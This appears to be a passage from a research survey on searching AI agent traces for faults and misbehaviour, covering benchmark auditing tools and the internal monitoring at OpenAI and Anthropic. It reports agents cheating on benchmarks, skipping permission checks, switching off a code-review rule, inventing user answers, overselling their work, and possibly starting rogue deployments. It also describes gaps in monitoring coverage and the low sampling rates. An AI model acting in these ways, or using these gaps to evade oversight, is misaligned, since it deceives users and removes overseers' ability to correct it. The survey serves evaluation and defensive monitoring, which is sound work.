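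However, the corrected score may be somewhat too high. Removing any group of very hard tasks would raise the average, and Kirgis and colleagues developed their definition of a faulty task by looking at tasks that agents almost always failed. The AI judges they used had instructions to consider only failed runs, so they could find undeserved failures but not undeserved passes. People then checked every task by hand, but only after seeing the judges' results.

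A team at Amazon had separately checked the same tasks, which provides a useful test. The table treats the manual check by Kirgis and colleagues as correct:

| Reviewer | Tasks judged faulty | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues, by hand | 25 | – | – |
| Amazon team, by hand | 24 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |

The two human teams agreed on only 41 of the 50 tasks (kappa 0.64), even though both had the benchmark's policy and answers. The AI judges found nearly all the faults but also flagged many tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound. The Amazon team had also called four of Claude's nine apparent false alarms faulty, so Claude may have been right about some of them.

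Traces also showed differences that the scores did not. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. Both models are old and 13 tasks is a small sample, but the difference would matter to an airline choosing between them.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that building better benchmarks can't replace searching traces, because nobody can foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks grow longer. Their example only partly supports this. Some answers in the 50 tasks contradicted the policy, which a careful reader of the tasks could have noticed without looking at any traces. Other faults appeared only when the test ran, such as a simulated customer who confused the direction of a flight.

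It is reasonable to judge finished work only by its result, even if the agent reached it by an unexpected route. But a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will do elsewhere, and an agent that copied a published answer will not find one for a company's private code. Kirgis and colleagues also compare two coding agents that fail the same task, one because of a small syntax error and the other because it deleted a whole branch of the project. Any pass-or-fail score would be the same for both, so the case for reading traces is strongest here.

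Critics can also object that AI judges bring back the problems they are supposed to solve, and that it is expensive for a strong model to read million-token traces. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one behaviour in a trace is much easier than carrying out a long task. They add that a judge reads each trace only a few times, whereas an agent processes its growing record at every step. Analysis is therefore cheaper than running more tests, but people still have to check the results because the judges had low precision on the airline tasks.

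Kirgis and colleagues want it to become normal for developers to release traces when they publish a model's scores, and for researchers to do so when they publish a benchmark. They propose giving outside evaluators controlled access to sensitive traces and keeping a public register of each benchmark's known faults. NIST (2025), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, also encourages evaluators to search for cheating and share what they find.

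If publishing traces becomes normal, readers will also need to know how often a problem changed the result. Kirgis and colleagues advise counting each behaviour separately in passing and failing runs. If an agent cheats in 10% of runs but fails all of those runs, the cheating has not inflated its score, though it may still be a safety concern.

### A timeline for a very long run

A scanner can count behaviours across thousands of traces without giving a reviewer much sense of how any one run unfolded. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents free software, built on Inspect Scout, for seeing how individual runs unfolded.

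The user starts by listing the activities to look for and defining each one. Transect then numbers the model's outputs in order and places everything else on the same timeline. Some scanners copy facts from the record, such as token use, messages from people and the points at which the software condensed the agent's memory. Others have a language model label what the agent was doing. A reviewer can select a stretch of the timeline to see its label, a short AI-written summary and excerpts from the trace, with a link to the full text. Transect also stores the labeling model's answers, so a reviewer can check how the model arrived at a label.

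Pilditch and colleagues tried this on a run that generated almost 13 million tokens, which would take a person about 680 hours to read at average speed. In the run, a Claude Opus 4.7 agent received a research question from an unpublished machine-learning paper and had to write its own paper. This main agent produced 580 outputs and launched 79 sub-agents to do parts of the work. The sub-agents accounted for 89% of the tokens.

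At the start of the timeline, the agent spent a long stretch sorting out permissions with a human operator. Writing and reviewing the paper later used about three-quarters of the new tokens, while developing ideas for a solution used about 22,000. Only two of the main agent's 580 outputs had the label "hypothesising". In both, the agent asked a sub-agent to work out the theory of a method it had already proposed.

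This suggests that the agent spent little effort on new ideas, but the labels could have missed some of that effort. Each output received only one main label, so an idea that came up during other work would not count. The activity labels also covered only the main agent's outputs, not the sub-agents' work. Transect labels a sub-agent by the instructions it received, so one told to survey the literature would keep that label even if it spent its whole run fixing code.

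Pilditch and colleagues searched three public registries for each work cited in the agent's paper and in the human researchers' paper. They found no match for 18 of the agent's 46 references and 4 of the researchers' 69. A missing match does not prove that the agent invented a reference, but a reviewer with an hour could start with those 18.

Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each output five times, and all five labels agreed for 474 of the 580 outputs (82%). This agreement shows consistency but is weak evidence of accuracy, because a model can make the same mistake five times. The agent was also Claude Opus 4.7, so the labeller and the agent may overlook the same things. Pilditch and colleagues did not compare the activity labels with independent human labels.

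The Transect case study also did not test whether reviewers work faster or judge runs more accurately with the tool. Links to the source should make a label quicker to check, but the linked checklist that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested did not help people catch more errors. A fair test of Transect would give reviewers long runs with known faults, some with the timeline and some with only the ordinary trace, and compare the faults found under each condition in the same amount of time.

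### How analysts can find what they expect

Anyone who searches traces with a language model has to choose the model, the definitions, the amount of text to judge at once and the statistics to calculate afterwards. Pilditch and colleagues warn that each of these choices can seem reasonable and the combination can still produce a finding that nobody else can reproduce. An honest analyst can produce such a finding by adjusting a scanner until its results look right.

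Suppose an evaluator suspects that a new agent refuses more tasks than the old one. The evaluator could use any of three judge models and either of two definitions of refusal, count messages or traces, and include or exclude unfinished runs. That makes 24 possible analyses. If the agents do not differ and each analysis has a 5% chance of showing a difference by accident, 24 independent analyses would have a 71% chance of showing at least one false difference. Analyses of the same traces overlap, so the real chance would be lower, but still above 5%.

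The published searches involved choices that could matter in this way. Dubois and colleagues changed their definition of refusal after seeing the scanner's results. The four reviews of the airline benchmark reached different counts of faulty tasks, ranging from 24 to 35. Default settings can also affect the outcome. Transect analyses the earliest successful attempt unless the user specifies otherwise, which is a poor choice for studying failures.

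Pilditch and colleagues and Dubois and colleagues recommend several safeguards:

- Develop the definitions on one set of traces, then fix them before analysing the traces that will support the conclusion.
- Include a category for behaviour that fits none of the definitions, because a forced choice can produce labels that are consistent and wrong.
- Have people label traces without seeing the scanner's verdict or knowing what result the researcher expects.
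- Keep the traces, prompts, settings, software versions and raw answers, so that others can check the work.
- Repeat the analysis with other models or wordings and report how much the results change. Transect's instructions for coding assistants include a test that renames the categories and keeps their definitions the same.

Fixing the definitions in advance does the most to prevent a biased result, but analysts must hold themselves to it because Transect does not enforce it. A strict rule against changes would also have stopped Dubois and colleagues from improving their scanner when they noticed a kind of refusal they had not expected. They could have followed the rule and still improved the scanner by treating the first set of traces as practice and testing the new definition on fresh ones.

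Good records let other people find mistakes later by re-examining the stored answers without paying for new ones, though running the same judge again may produce different labels. A second team is a stronger check if it works independently, as Amazon's did on the airline tasks. Kirgis and colleagues could recalculate the average score using Amazon's list of faulty tasks. If the score were still close to 40%, the doubling would not depend much on who checked the tasks.

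## Clustering and other ways to choose which traces to read

A scanner finds only behaviour that someone has thought to define. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench. Some agents ran "git log", which lists a project's recorded changes, and copied the official fix from the list. When the researchers showed one of these commands to Claude Opus 4.6, it judged it to be a routine step in an investigation. The model identified the cheating only after they gave it a report describing the exploit.

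A team that doesn't know what to look for can group similar traces and read a few from each group, or compare one agent's traces with another's. It can also pick out traces that are unusually long, that contain many errors or on which several models disagree.

### How clustering works

Clustering groups traces, or parts of them, by similarity without fixing the categories beforehand. A typical procedure has seven steps:

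1. Cut each trace into segments, such as single tool calls. A long trace contains many activities, and treating it as one item would blur them together.
2. Have a language model summarise each segment in a sentence. Some teams skip this step.
3. Turn each summary into a vector, which is a list of numbers. An embedding model does this, and gives texts with similar meanings similar numbers.
4. Group the vectors that lie close together. In k-means, a common method, the analyst chooses the number of groups. The software places a centre for each one, assigns every vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
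5. Label each group, usually by showing a model some of its members.
6. Read a few segments from each group in the original traces to check the label.
7. Count the traces in each group. Counting segments would exaggerate some problems, because one stuck agent can repeat an action hundreds of times.

The summaries in step 2 keep the software from grouping traces by subject. Two agents that search for a function in different programs are doing the same thing, but their commands may have few words in common. In a test by Zhong and colleagues on SWE-bench traces, a reviewer would have had to go through 31 actions to reach the first case of cheating without the summaries, compared with 3 with them. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same problem by deleting project names.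 It also deletes phrases such as "tests passed", which would cause runs to be grouped by outcome instead of by behaviour.

### An example with twelve traces

Suppose the shop with the billing program gives its agents twelve small jobs. A model summarises each trace, and the software sorts the summaries into three groups.

| Trace | Summary | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corrected the tax rounding, tests passed | A |
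| 2 | Corrected a date format, tests passed | A |
| 3 | Corrected a discount rule, tests passed | A |
| 4 | Corrected a postage rate, tests passed | A |
| 5 | Corrected a currency symbol, tests passed | A |
| 6 | Could not read a PDF, package missing | B |
| 7 | Could not draw a chart, package missing | B |
| 8 | Could not resize a photo, package missing | B |
| 9 | Could not open a spreadsheet, package missing | B |
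| 10 | Deleted temporary files to free disk space | C |
| 11 | Deleted log files to free disk space | C |
| 12 | Deleted backup files to free disk space | C |

A model might label the groups "fixes billing code", "stopped by a missing package" and "frees disk space". The second group is immediately useful because it contains a third of the traces and a developer could probably fix the cause in a few minutes.

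Trace 12 is the most serious because the shop may have lost its only copies of its customer data. But its summary differs from trace 10's by a single word. An embedding model, which compares meanings instead of counting words, would still place the two close together because both summaries describe the same chore. A reviewer who opens one random trace from group C has a one in three chance of opening trace 12. In a real archive the group might contain 300 traces, and reading five at random would give a less than 2% chance of finding it. Some teams read the trace nearest the centre of each group because it is the most typical, and they could miss trace 12 every time.

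Asking for four groups instead of three might separate trace 12 from the others, but it might just as easily split the billing repairs into two groups, because the software has no information about which differences matter to the shop.

A summary can also omit the important fact before any grouping takes place. Trace 1 could be the billing trace in which the agent edited a test to make it pass. Its summary is accurate but doesn't mention the edit, so no way of grouping the summaries would reveal it.

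### Asking a question first

Transluce's tool, Docent, has a model describe each trace before it groups anything. The user starts with a question, such as why the agent got stuck. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model writes a short text about how each trace matches the question. A large model then proposes groups, and a smaller one assigns the texts to them. In an example with 100 traces from Transluce's current documentation, the software calls a model once per trace, then once more with all the answers to group them.

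The question makes the groups easier to use but limits what they can contain. If the shop asked why its agents got stuck, group B would appear without trace 12, because that agent finished its job. Trace 12 would stand out if the shop asked whether an agent had deleted anything it could not restore, but the shop would ask that only if someone had already thought of the danger.

A broad question can find behavior that nobody would have written a scanner for. Meng and colleagues asked Docent whether the agent had ever done anything completely irrelevant to its task. Docent returned ten examples in which GPT-4o got stuck on a security task and began to write gibberish, including a passage about "chestnut facts".

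Anthropic had built a similar system, Clio, in 2024 to study how people used Claude without having staff read their conversations. In Clio, a model extracts facts about each conversation, such as its topic, software turns these facts into vectors and clusters them, and a model names the clusters and arranges them in a hierarchy. Anthropic also used Clio to find networks of accounts producing spam, a kind of misuse that suits clustering because many accounts do nearly the same thing. To protect privacy, however, Clio hides clusters that come from too few people, so one person's unusual and harmful request would not appear.

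### What Docent found in evaluation data

Transluce had GPT-4o attempt 79 capture-the-flag tasks from InterCode five times each, then used Docent to group the reasons the agent got stuck. Many involved missing tools, so the researchers had Docent group those tools by type. They then turned on internet access and installed the missing packages. The solve rate rose to 78%, or about 37 more successes in 395 runs.

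Eleven tasks remained unsolved in all five attempts. The researchers went through these by hand and found that four were broken:

- In one, the agent found the right flag, but the answer key had a mistake involving a backslash.
- Two required the agent to look at an image, which its software did not allow.
- One asked for the registered owner of an internet address, and the owner had changed since someone wrote the task.

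No run could pass these four tasks as they stood. Leaving them out would raise the solve rate from 78% to about 82%. The agent solved five of the other seven tasks after the researchers gave it a little help, such as a reminder to open a file named "hidden".

Clustering worked well for the missing packages because the same fault had stopped many runs. The broken tasks had several different causes, so someone had to look at them individually. People have to check Docent's results even for common faults because its summaries often contain false positives, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge.

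In a later investigation, Transluce looked into why GPT-5.1 Codex, an OpenAI coding model, scored 6.5 percentage points lower than its predecessor on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, although both models ran in the same software. Transluce picked the tasks on which the newer model did worse and compared its failed runs with the older model's successful ones. 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce*, a page about the group on a mathematics educator's website, reports that the newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs, compared with 29% for the older one.

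Transluce attributes the whole drop to time-outs. That may be right, but time-outs rose by 20 points while the score fell by only 6.5, so probably either many of the extra time-outs were in runs that would have failed anyway, or the newer model did better when it finished. The agent's instructions never mentioned a time limit, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would do with more time. Counting how each run ended would have revealed the same gap in time-outs without a model reading any traces, and is a sensible first check whenever a score drops.

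### Comparing one group of traces with another

If one model cheats in a way that others don't, its traces should contain actions that are rare in theirs. Hodoscope looks for these differences. It cuts traces into single tool calls, summarises and embeds each one, and places them on a two-dimensional map. For every point on the map, it then calculates

difference = density of this group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

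A high value means the group does something there much more often than the others. The reviewer can explore the map or follow a suggested reading order. The order favours points with high values and points far from those already chosen, so the reviewer doesn't read many copies of the same command.

Zhong and colleagues tried this on three collections with over 63,000 actions in total:

- **Commit0.** Agents have to rewrite code that someone has removed from a project. The researchers compared several models and looked most closely at MiniMax-M2.5.
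- **ImpossibleBench.** Agents can pass these coding tasks only by cheating. The researchers compared GPT-5's actions on these tasks with its actions on ordinary ones.
- **SWE-bench.** The researchers compared a model named iQuest-Coder with four others. Its test environment had accidentally exposed future repairs.

They then counted how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first one that was clearly cheating. The table gives averages over ten repeats.

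| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Densest parts of the map first, no comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Actions that fit other groups' clusters worst | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| Spread evenly over the map | 11 | 149 | 40 |

Hodoscope reached the cheating 6 to 23 times sooner than random reading did. On two of the three collections, though, starting with the target group's most common kinds of action worked about as well as comparing the groups, because the cheating was common. The comparison mattered only on ImpossibleBench, where the researchers could expect the groups to differ because the impossible tasks reward only cheating.

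The third row comes from HDBSCAN, a clustering method that can leave an item outside every group. Even with its best settings, chosen using the correct answers, it did worse on SWE-bench than reading traces at random.

A reviewer would probably save less time than the table suggests. The researchers used fixed rules to identify cheating, so their count applies to a human reviewer only if that person would recognise each case immediately. Claude Opus 4.6 didn't recognise "git log" as cheating, and a tired reviewer might not either. The researchers also counted only actions from the group that contained the cheating, and someone who didn't know which model to suspect would have to look at several groups. However, the text before the first case was less than 5% of the length of an average trace, so a reviewer could also read some of the surrounding steps.

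The Commit0 cheating was a new discovery. Agents could recover the missing code from the project's history. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Its average running time rose from 376 seconds to 1,404, which is consistent with it having copied the code before. Four other models each lost about 12.5 points, but this is weaker evidence. Scores move in steps of 6.25 points, which implies only 16 tasks, so a 12.5-point loss is two tasks and could happen by chance in a rerun.

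The method needs suitable groups to compare. A company with only one agent could compare this month's version with last month's, or compare the same agent on two kinds of work. If all the groups cheat equally often, the comparison won't reveal the cheating. Many of the differences it does find will be harmless, since a new version may just debug differently.

### Length, errors and complaints

The cheapest selection rules use facts that the software has already recorded, such as the length of a trace, its cost or the number of failed tool calls. Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026), in *Signals*, compared two such rules with random sampling. They used τ-bench's customer-service traces, which cover a shop as well as the airline, and drew 100 with each method:

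- **Random.** Every trace had the same chance of selection.
- **Length.** The customer had sent at least ten messages.
- **Signals.** Simple rules looked for signs such as a customer rephrasing a request or asking for a human, an agent repeating itself, or a tool call that returned nothing useful. Signs of success, such as thanks, also counted.

Three annotators read all 300 traces without knowing how each had been chosen. They marked a trace as useful if it would give a developer at least one plausible idea for improving the agent.

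| Traces marked useful | Random | Length | Signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54% | 74% | 82% |
| Agent failed the task | 76% | 84% | 96% |
| Agent succeeded | 41% | 50% | 67% |

Choosing traces by length and choosing them by signals both clearly beat random sampling. The overall gap between the two could be due to chance (p = 0.23), so a team that already sorts its traces by length has no strong reason to expect signals to work much better.

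The length rule worked partly by picking failed runs, which made up 70% of its sample and 37% of the random sample. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for this, the length rule's rate fell to 63%, while the rate for signals fell only to 78%. A team with a score for every run could therefore get much of the length rule's benefit by reading failed runs first. When runs have no score, as is often the case for deployed agents, length may be a useful substitute.

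The experiment held the number of traces equal but not the reading time, and long conversations take longer to read. The length rule found 37% more useful traces than random sampling, so it would have found fewer per hour if its traces took more than 37% longer to read on average. For signals, that threshold is 52%.

A trace can also count as useful much more easily than it can count as harmful. More than half of the random traces were rated useful, and the annotators agreed only moderately about which ones were, so the experiment provides little evidence about finding misconduct. Chen and colleagues point out that their rules miss traces that run smoothly but are wrong. In the billing trace, nobody complained and the agent finished in a few steps. Its failed test runs might trigger a signal, but ordinary debugging would trigger it too.

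hamel.dev's *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, a guide for people who build AI products, warns that extreme values may have nothing to do with quality. It lists similar weaknesses for other rules. Negative user feedback misses problems that users don't report, and a model that flags likely failures favours the kinds it can already recognise.

### Disagreement between models

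Another rule sends a person the steps on which several models disagree. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović (2026), in *AgentSim*, use it to check traces of agents that search document collections, which they produce as training data. One model proposes the next step, and two others evaluate the proposal and may change it. The software then calculates a divergence score:

DS = 1 − (largest number of models that agree ÷ number of models)

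It flags a step for human review if the score is above 0.4. With three models, there are three possible results:

- All three agree: 1 − 3/3 = 0, and the step passes.
- Two agree and one differs: 1 − 2/3 = 0.33, and the step passes.
- All three differ: 1 − 1/3 = 0.67, and the software flags the step.

A person therefore sees a step only if each model chose something different. The reviewer accepts the best version, rewrites it, or discards the whole trace. A second reviewer checks 10% of these decisions.

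This threshold wouldn't work for a team that asks three monitors whether a trace is bad. With only two possible answers, at least two monitors always agree, so the score never exceeds 0.33 and nobody reviews any traces. The team could lower the threshold to 0.3, which would flag every split vote, or add a fourth monitor, since a two-two split scores 0.5.

Disagreement also misses errors that the models share. If three monitors all considered "git log" a routine command, their disagreement score would be 0. AgentSim separately checks how well the cited documents support an answer. In a sample of 5,320 steps, 73.4% fell below the threshold for this check, and the software responds by searching again. Sending all of these steps to human reviewers would have overwhelmed them, so it makes sense to keep human review for problems that software can't repair.

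### Finding a single severe act

Clustering can miss a fault that happens only once, because it depends on repetition. If an agent deletes the backups in one run, that deletion is a single point on the map, usually among many harmless deletions, whereas a fault that stops 40 runs forms a group large enough for a reviewer to notice, count the runs and fix the fault. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in very few traces may not form a visible cluster. The cheating in their tests was much more common, at 1.1% of actions on ImpossibleBench and about 2% on SWE-bench. Docent's documentation suggests dividing failures into smaller and smaller groups, but its sample instructions are for finding faults that are common in the data.

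Some selection methods avoid unusual traces. Ayyad and colleagues wanted to estimate a coding agent's score without running a whole benchmark. They grouped the tasks by whether the agent had passed them before, then chose the tasks whose earlier traces were closest to the centre of each group. With 10% of the tasks, the median error was below 5%. Typical traces work well for estimating a score, but a reviewer who chose them from the shop's archive would be less likely to read trace 12.

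Hodoscope's results suggest that reading the oddest traces instead doesn't work well. Spreading the reading evenly over the map did worse than choosing at random, and looking for actions that fit no cluster did badly on SWE-bench. Most strange actions are harmless, so a reviewer can spend hours on them without finding a problem.

A better remedy is to select actions by their possible consequences. A rule can pick out every deletion, payment and message to someone outside the company, whatever its cluster. In the example, a rule for deletions would select traces 10, 11 and 12. If there were 300 deletions, a model could answer a second question about each, such as what the agent deleted and whether a copy exists. Grouping those answers would separate the backups from the temporary files, because the answers would include what the agent deleted. Someone still has to list the dangerous kinds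 of action beforehand, but that is easier than predicting every way an agent might misbehave.

The team also has to decide how to combine the scores of many steps into one score for a run. Suppose a monitor gives one step in a 200-step run a 10 for risk and every other step a 1. The average is about 1.05, so the run would rank below one in which every step scored 2. Ranking by the highest score would put it first. *TRACER* (2026), which used measures of uncertainty to predict which runs would fail, reports that a method based on the highest values worked better than adding or multiplying the measures, which diluted the rare decisive moments. Long runs may again need a higher threshold to limit false alarms.

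The guide on hamel.dev advises keeping some random traces in every batch to help find failures that the other rules miss. This works for fairly common faults that nobody has thought of, but not for a single deletion in 100,000 runs.

Once reviewers have found a new kind of misbehaviour, they can describe it to a monitor, which then checks every trace for it. Zhong and colleagues tested this by adding six examples of cheating from ImpossibleBench to a monitor's instructions. At a 5% false-positive rate, recall rose from 36% to 44% for the older GPT-4.1 but fell from 86% to 58% for GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made the stronger model focus on those particular tricks. A team that adds examples should therefore retest the monitor on labelled traces, including some with other kinds of cheating.

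## Monitoring of agents in everyday use

A company that monitors its agents at work receives new traces all day, whereas someone who searches test results for cheating has a finished set. An agent at work may also have done real damage by the time anyone looks at its trace. OpenAI and Anthropic have released figures on how they monitor the agents their own staff use, and Transluce has measured two kinds of misbehaviour in thousands of ordinary coding sessions.

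### OpenAI's coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it monitored 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents. The monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything each agent saw, wrote and did, including its reasoning. Over about five months, the monitoring covered tens of millions of traces. It produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, which went to people, and none of the highest severity.

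If "tens of millions" means 10 to 50 million, these alerts led people to see between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 traces. Employees also read some traces during their own work. There were about 46 alerts a week. Reviewing all 1,000 at 15 minutes each would take 250 hours, less than a third of one person's working time over the five months.

Some of the agents had tried to upload files to the public internet. Another agent, asked the time hundreds of times, began replying with instructions to delete security keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attack. When a monitor flags a trace like this, a person still has to work out what happened.

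OpenAI had found no sabotage or sandbagging. By the rule of three, no top-level alerts in 10 million traces would put the rate of such alerts below 3 in 10 million. The limit on severe misbehaviour itself is higher if the monitor misses some cases, for example 300 in 10 million if it detects only one case in a hundred. Nobody knows what share of real sabotage the monitor would detect, because there are no confirmed cases to test it on.

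OpenAI sends the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes, and the reviewers then need more time to decide. In half an hour, an agent that kept writing at 99 tokens a second, the speed Su and colleagues give for GPT-5 models, would produce almost 180,000 more tokens. Review within this time can limit the damage from a slow mistake, but it comes too late to stop a deletion.

### Agreement with employees' reports

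OpenAI's monitor flagged everything that employees had reported, but as GovAI warned, they may have noticed only the obvious cases. An invented example with 100 bad traces shows how misleading the match could be:

| | Obvious | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad traces | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Employees report | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Monitor flags | 30 | 7 | 37 |

The monitor flags all 20 of the reported traces, but its recall is only 37%.

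Ecologists use a similar comparison to estimate how many animals live in an area. They catch and mark some, release them, and check what share of a second catch is marked. Here, the calculation gives 20 × 37 ÷ 20 = 37 bad traces in total, which would mean that the monitor had missed none, when it had actually missed 63. The method works only if the animals in the first catch are no easier to catch again than the others, but obvious bad traces are easier for both employees and monitors to catch.

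Finding all 20 reports also wouldn't rule out a miss rate of up to about 15%, even if they were a random sample of all bad traces. Planted traces are a better test, especially if some are subtle.

### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic monitors some kinds of internal traffic much more closely than others. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's 186-page document, lists these rates for checks after the fact:

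| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent software | The model's output | All |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | The model's output | 5% |
| Impactful tool calls by common coding agents | The prompt and the output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | The prompt and the output | 0.2% |
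| Everything else | The prompt and the output | 0.02%, not consistently |

A monitor that reads only the output doesn't have the user's request, so it might flag a deletion the user asked for or miss one the user had forbidden.

Longer runs are more likely to be checked at least once. If Anthropic samples each request to the model separately, a run with 100 requests has an 18% chance of at least one check at the 0.2% rate, and a 2% chance at the 0.02% rate. One check can reveal much of a run, because an agent's prompt normally includes the record of its earlier steps. This may be why about half of the text from agent software reaches the more thorough monitor at some point, although that monitor checks only a quarter of the impactful tool calls. No later prompt includes the last action in a run, so if an agent ends its work by deleting a database, that call has only a 25% chance of being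 checked.

A second stage then filters out the monitors' false alarms, leaving about 50 traces a week for researchers to read. OpenAI's figures work out to 46 a week. The similar numbers are poor evidence that agents at the two companies misbehave equally often, because a company can set its threshold to match the time its reviewers have.

### Agents outside the monitored traffic

The monitors don't cover all of Anthropic's agents. In one case that ai.rud.is describes, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Neither the employee's logging nor the automatic monitoring covered this work. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of computing jobs.

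People discovered the deletion because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a record. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents from skipping the permission checks. For a known danger like this one, such controls may be more useful than a monitor because they work before the deletion. Investigators would still need a trace to learn what the agent was trying to do.

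Less than 0.1% of OpenAI's coding traffic went unmonitored, mainly traffic from custom or locally run software. If the total was 10 million traces, that could still be about 10,000. The unmonitored traces may also be riskier than average, because people often build custom software for unusual work.

The 99.9% figure covers only coding traffic, so outsiders can't tell from it how much of OpenAI's training and evaluation activity was monitored. This matters because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an evaluation. OpenAI later searched its past activity for similar cases.

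Anthropic had a similar weakness. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that its work on monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but in general it ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to the company that, by Anthropic's own account, its earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months.

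Since then, Anthropic has extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its leading models as agents. It has also built a real-time check for evaluations. If a model aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the check blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

### What the companies have published

| | OpenAI, March 2026 | Anthropic, August 2026 |
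|---|---|---|
| Traffic monitored | 99.9% of internal coding traffic | 0.02% to 100%, depending on the type |
| Traces sent to people | About 1,000 in five months | About 50 a week |
| Number of reviewers | – | – |
| Usual delay before review | Up to 30 minutes for serious cases | – |

A dash marks a figure the company does not seem to have published. The coverage figures are not directly comparable because OpenAI's describes one kind of traffic and Anthropic's describe several.

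If GovAI is right that only these two companies have published such information, there are no public figures for Google or Meta on coverage, flags, reviewers or delay. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) mentions a roadmap that Google DeepMind published in June 2026 for monitoring its internal agents. It also mentions an incident in March in which an agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. This is only one known case, so the delay may not be typical.

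For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could make these deployments very hard to shut down.

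The companies decided which of their private information METR could publish, and each could have left the project without public notice. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between them, so a missing figure for Google or Meta is not evidence that the company monitors less.

### Misbehaviour in 8,600 coding sessions

Company reports give little idea of how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. For Transluce, Zhang used AI judges to look for two behaviours in 8,600 coding sessions, some from the public SWE-chat collection and the rest from Transluce's own staff:

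- **Overselling.** The agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to believe that the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the trace supports.
- **Monitor evasion.** The agent weakens or skips a check on its work without the user's permission.

The agent in the billing trace did both when it changed the test and then reported that it had corrected the rounding.

A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one severe case, a project required someone to approve new code before it was added to the main version. The agent switched off this rule, added its own code and switched the rule back on. In another, an agent was supposed to ask the user about design decisions, but its question tool was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented answers and recorded them as the user's decisions.

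Zhang developed the judges in several steps:

1. Claude Fable turned a short description of each behaviour and some annotated examples into detailed instructions, which people then edited.
2. A judge applied the instructions to 100 random sessions. People checked severe flags, compared the results with a small set of human labels, and rewrote the instructions.
3. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best case against each severe flag and decided whether to overturn it. People reviewed the disagreements and revised the instructions again.
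4. Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions with the final instructions.

These steps mainly guard against false alarms in severe cases. They test recall less well, because at a rate of 2%, 100 random sessions would contain only about two severe cases of each behaviour. The study doesn't report precision or recall for the final judges.

| | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling, all cases | 34.7% | 5.7% |
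| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion, all cases | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |

The severe rates of around 2% come only from SWE-chat. Across both collections, the rate for each behaviour is about 1.1%. One user accounted for 41 of the roughly 95 cases of severe monitor evasion in SWE-chat. Zhang suggests this may be because the user's sessions had explicit rules about code review. A team with strict review rules may therefore record more violations than a careless one, because its agents have more rules to break.

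The high rate of overselling also needs careful interpretation, because the judges counted a session if the agent made even one misleading claim, including one it later corrected. Long sessions give an agent more chances to make such a claim. The judges may have undercounted severe cases, however, because they could call a case severe only if the trace contained strong evidence, and they often could not see how much a skipped test mattered. Zhang also found it hard to detect lies by omission, because the judge has to check the whole trace to confirm that the agent never did something.

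Claude Opus 4.6 produced 78% of the SWE-chat sessions in the overselling results. The rates for other models are not comparable with its rate because people used them for different tasks. The newer Opus 4.7 oversold its work in 17% of sessions, half the rate of Opus 4.6, but it had only 46 sessions.

OpenAI's monitor raised moderate alerts on at most 0.01% of traces. If OpenAI's agents had severely oversold their work as often as the agents in Transluce's own sessions, 10 million traces would contain about 10,000 such cases, ten times the number of alerts. OpenAI may have much better-behaved agents, stricter criteria for an alert, or a monitor that misses many cases. It is impossible to tell which from these figures, because nobody has applied the same definitions to both sets of traces.

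### Storing the records

Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. They argue that storing and processing a record of every model call, reasoning step and tool call becomes impractically expensive.

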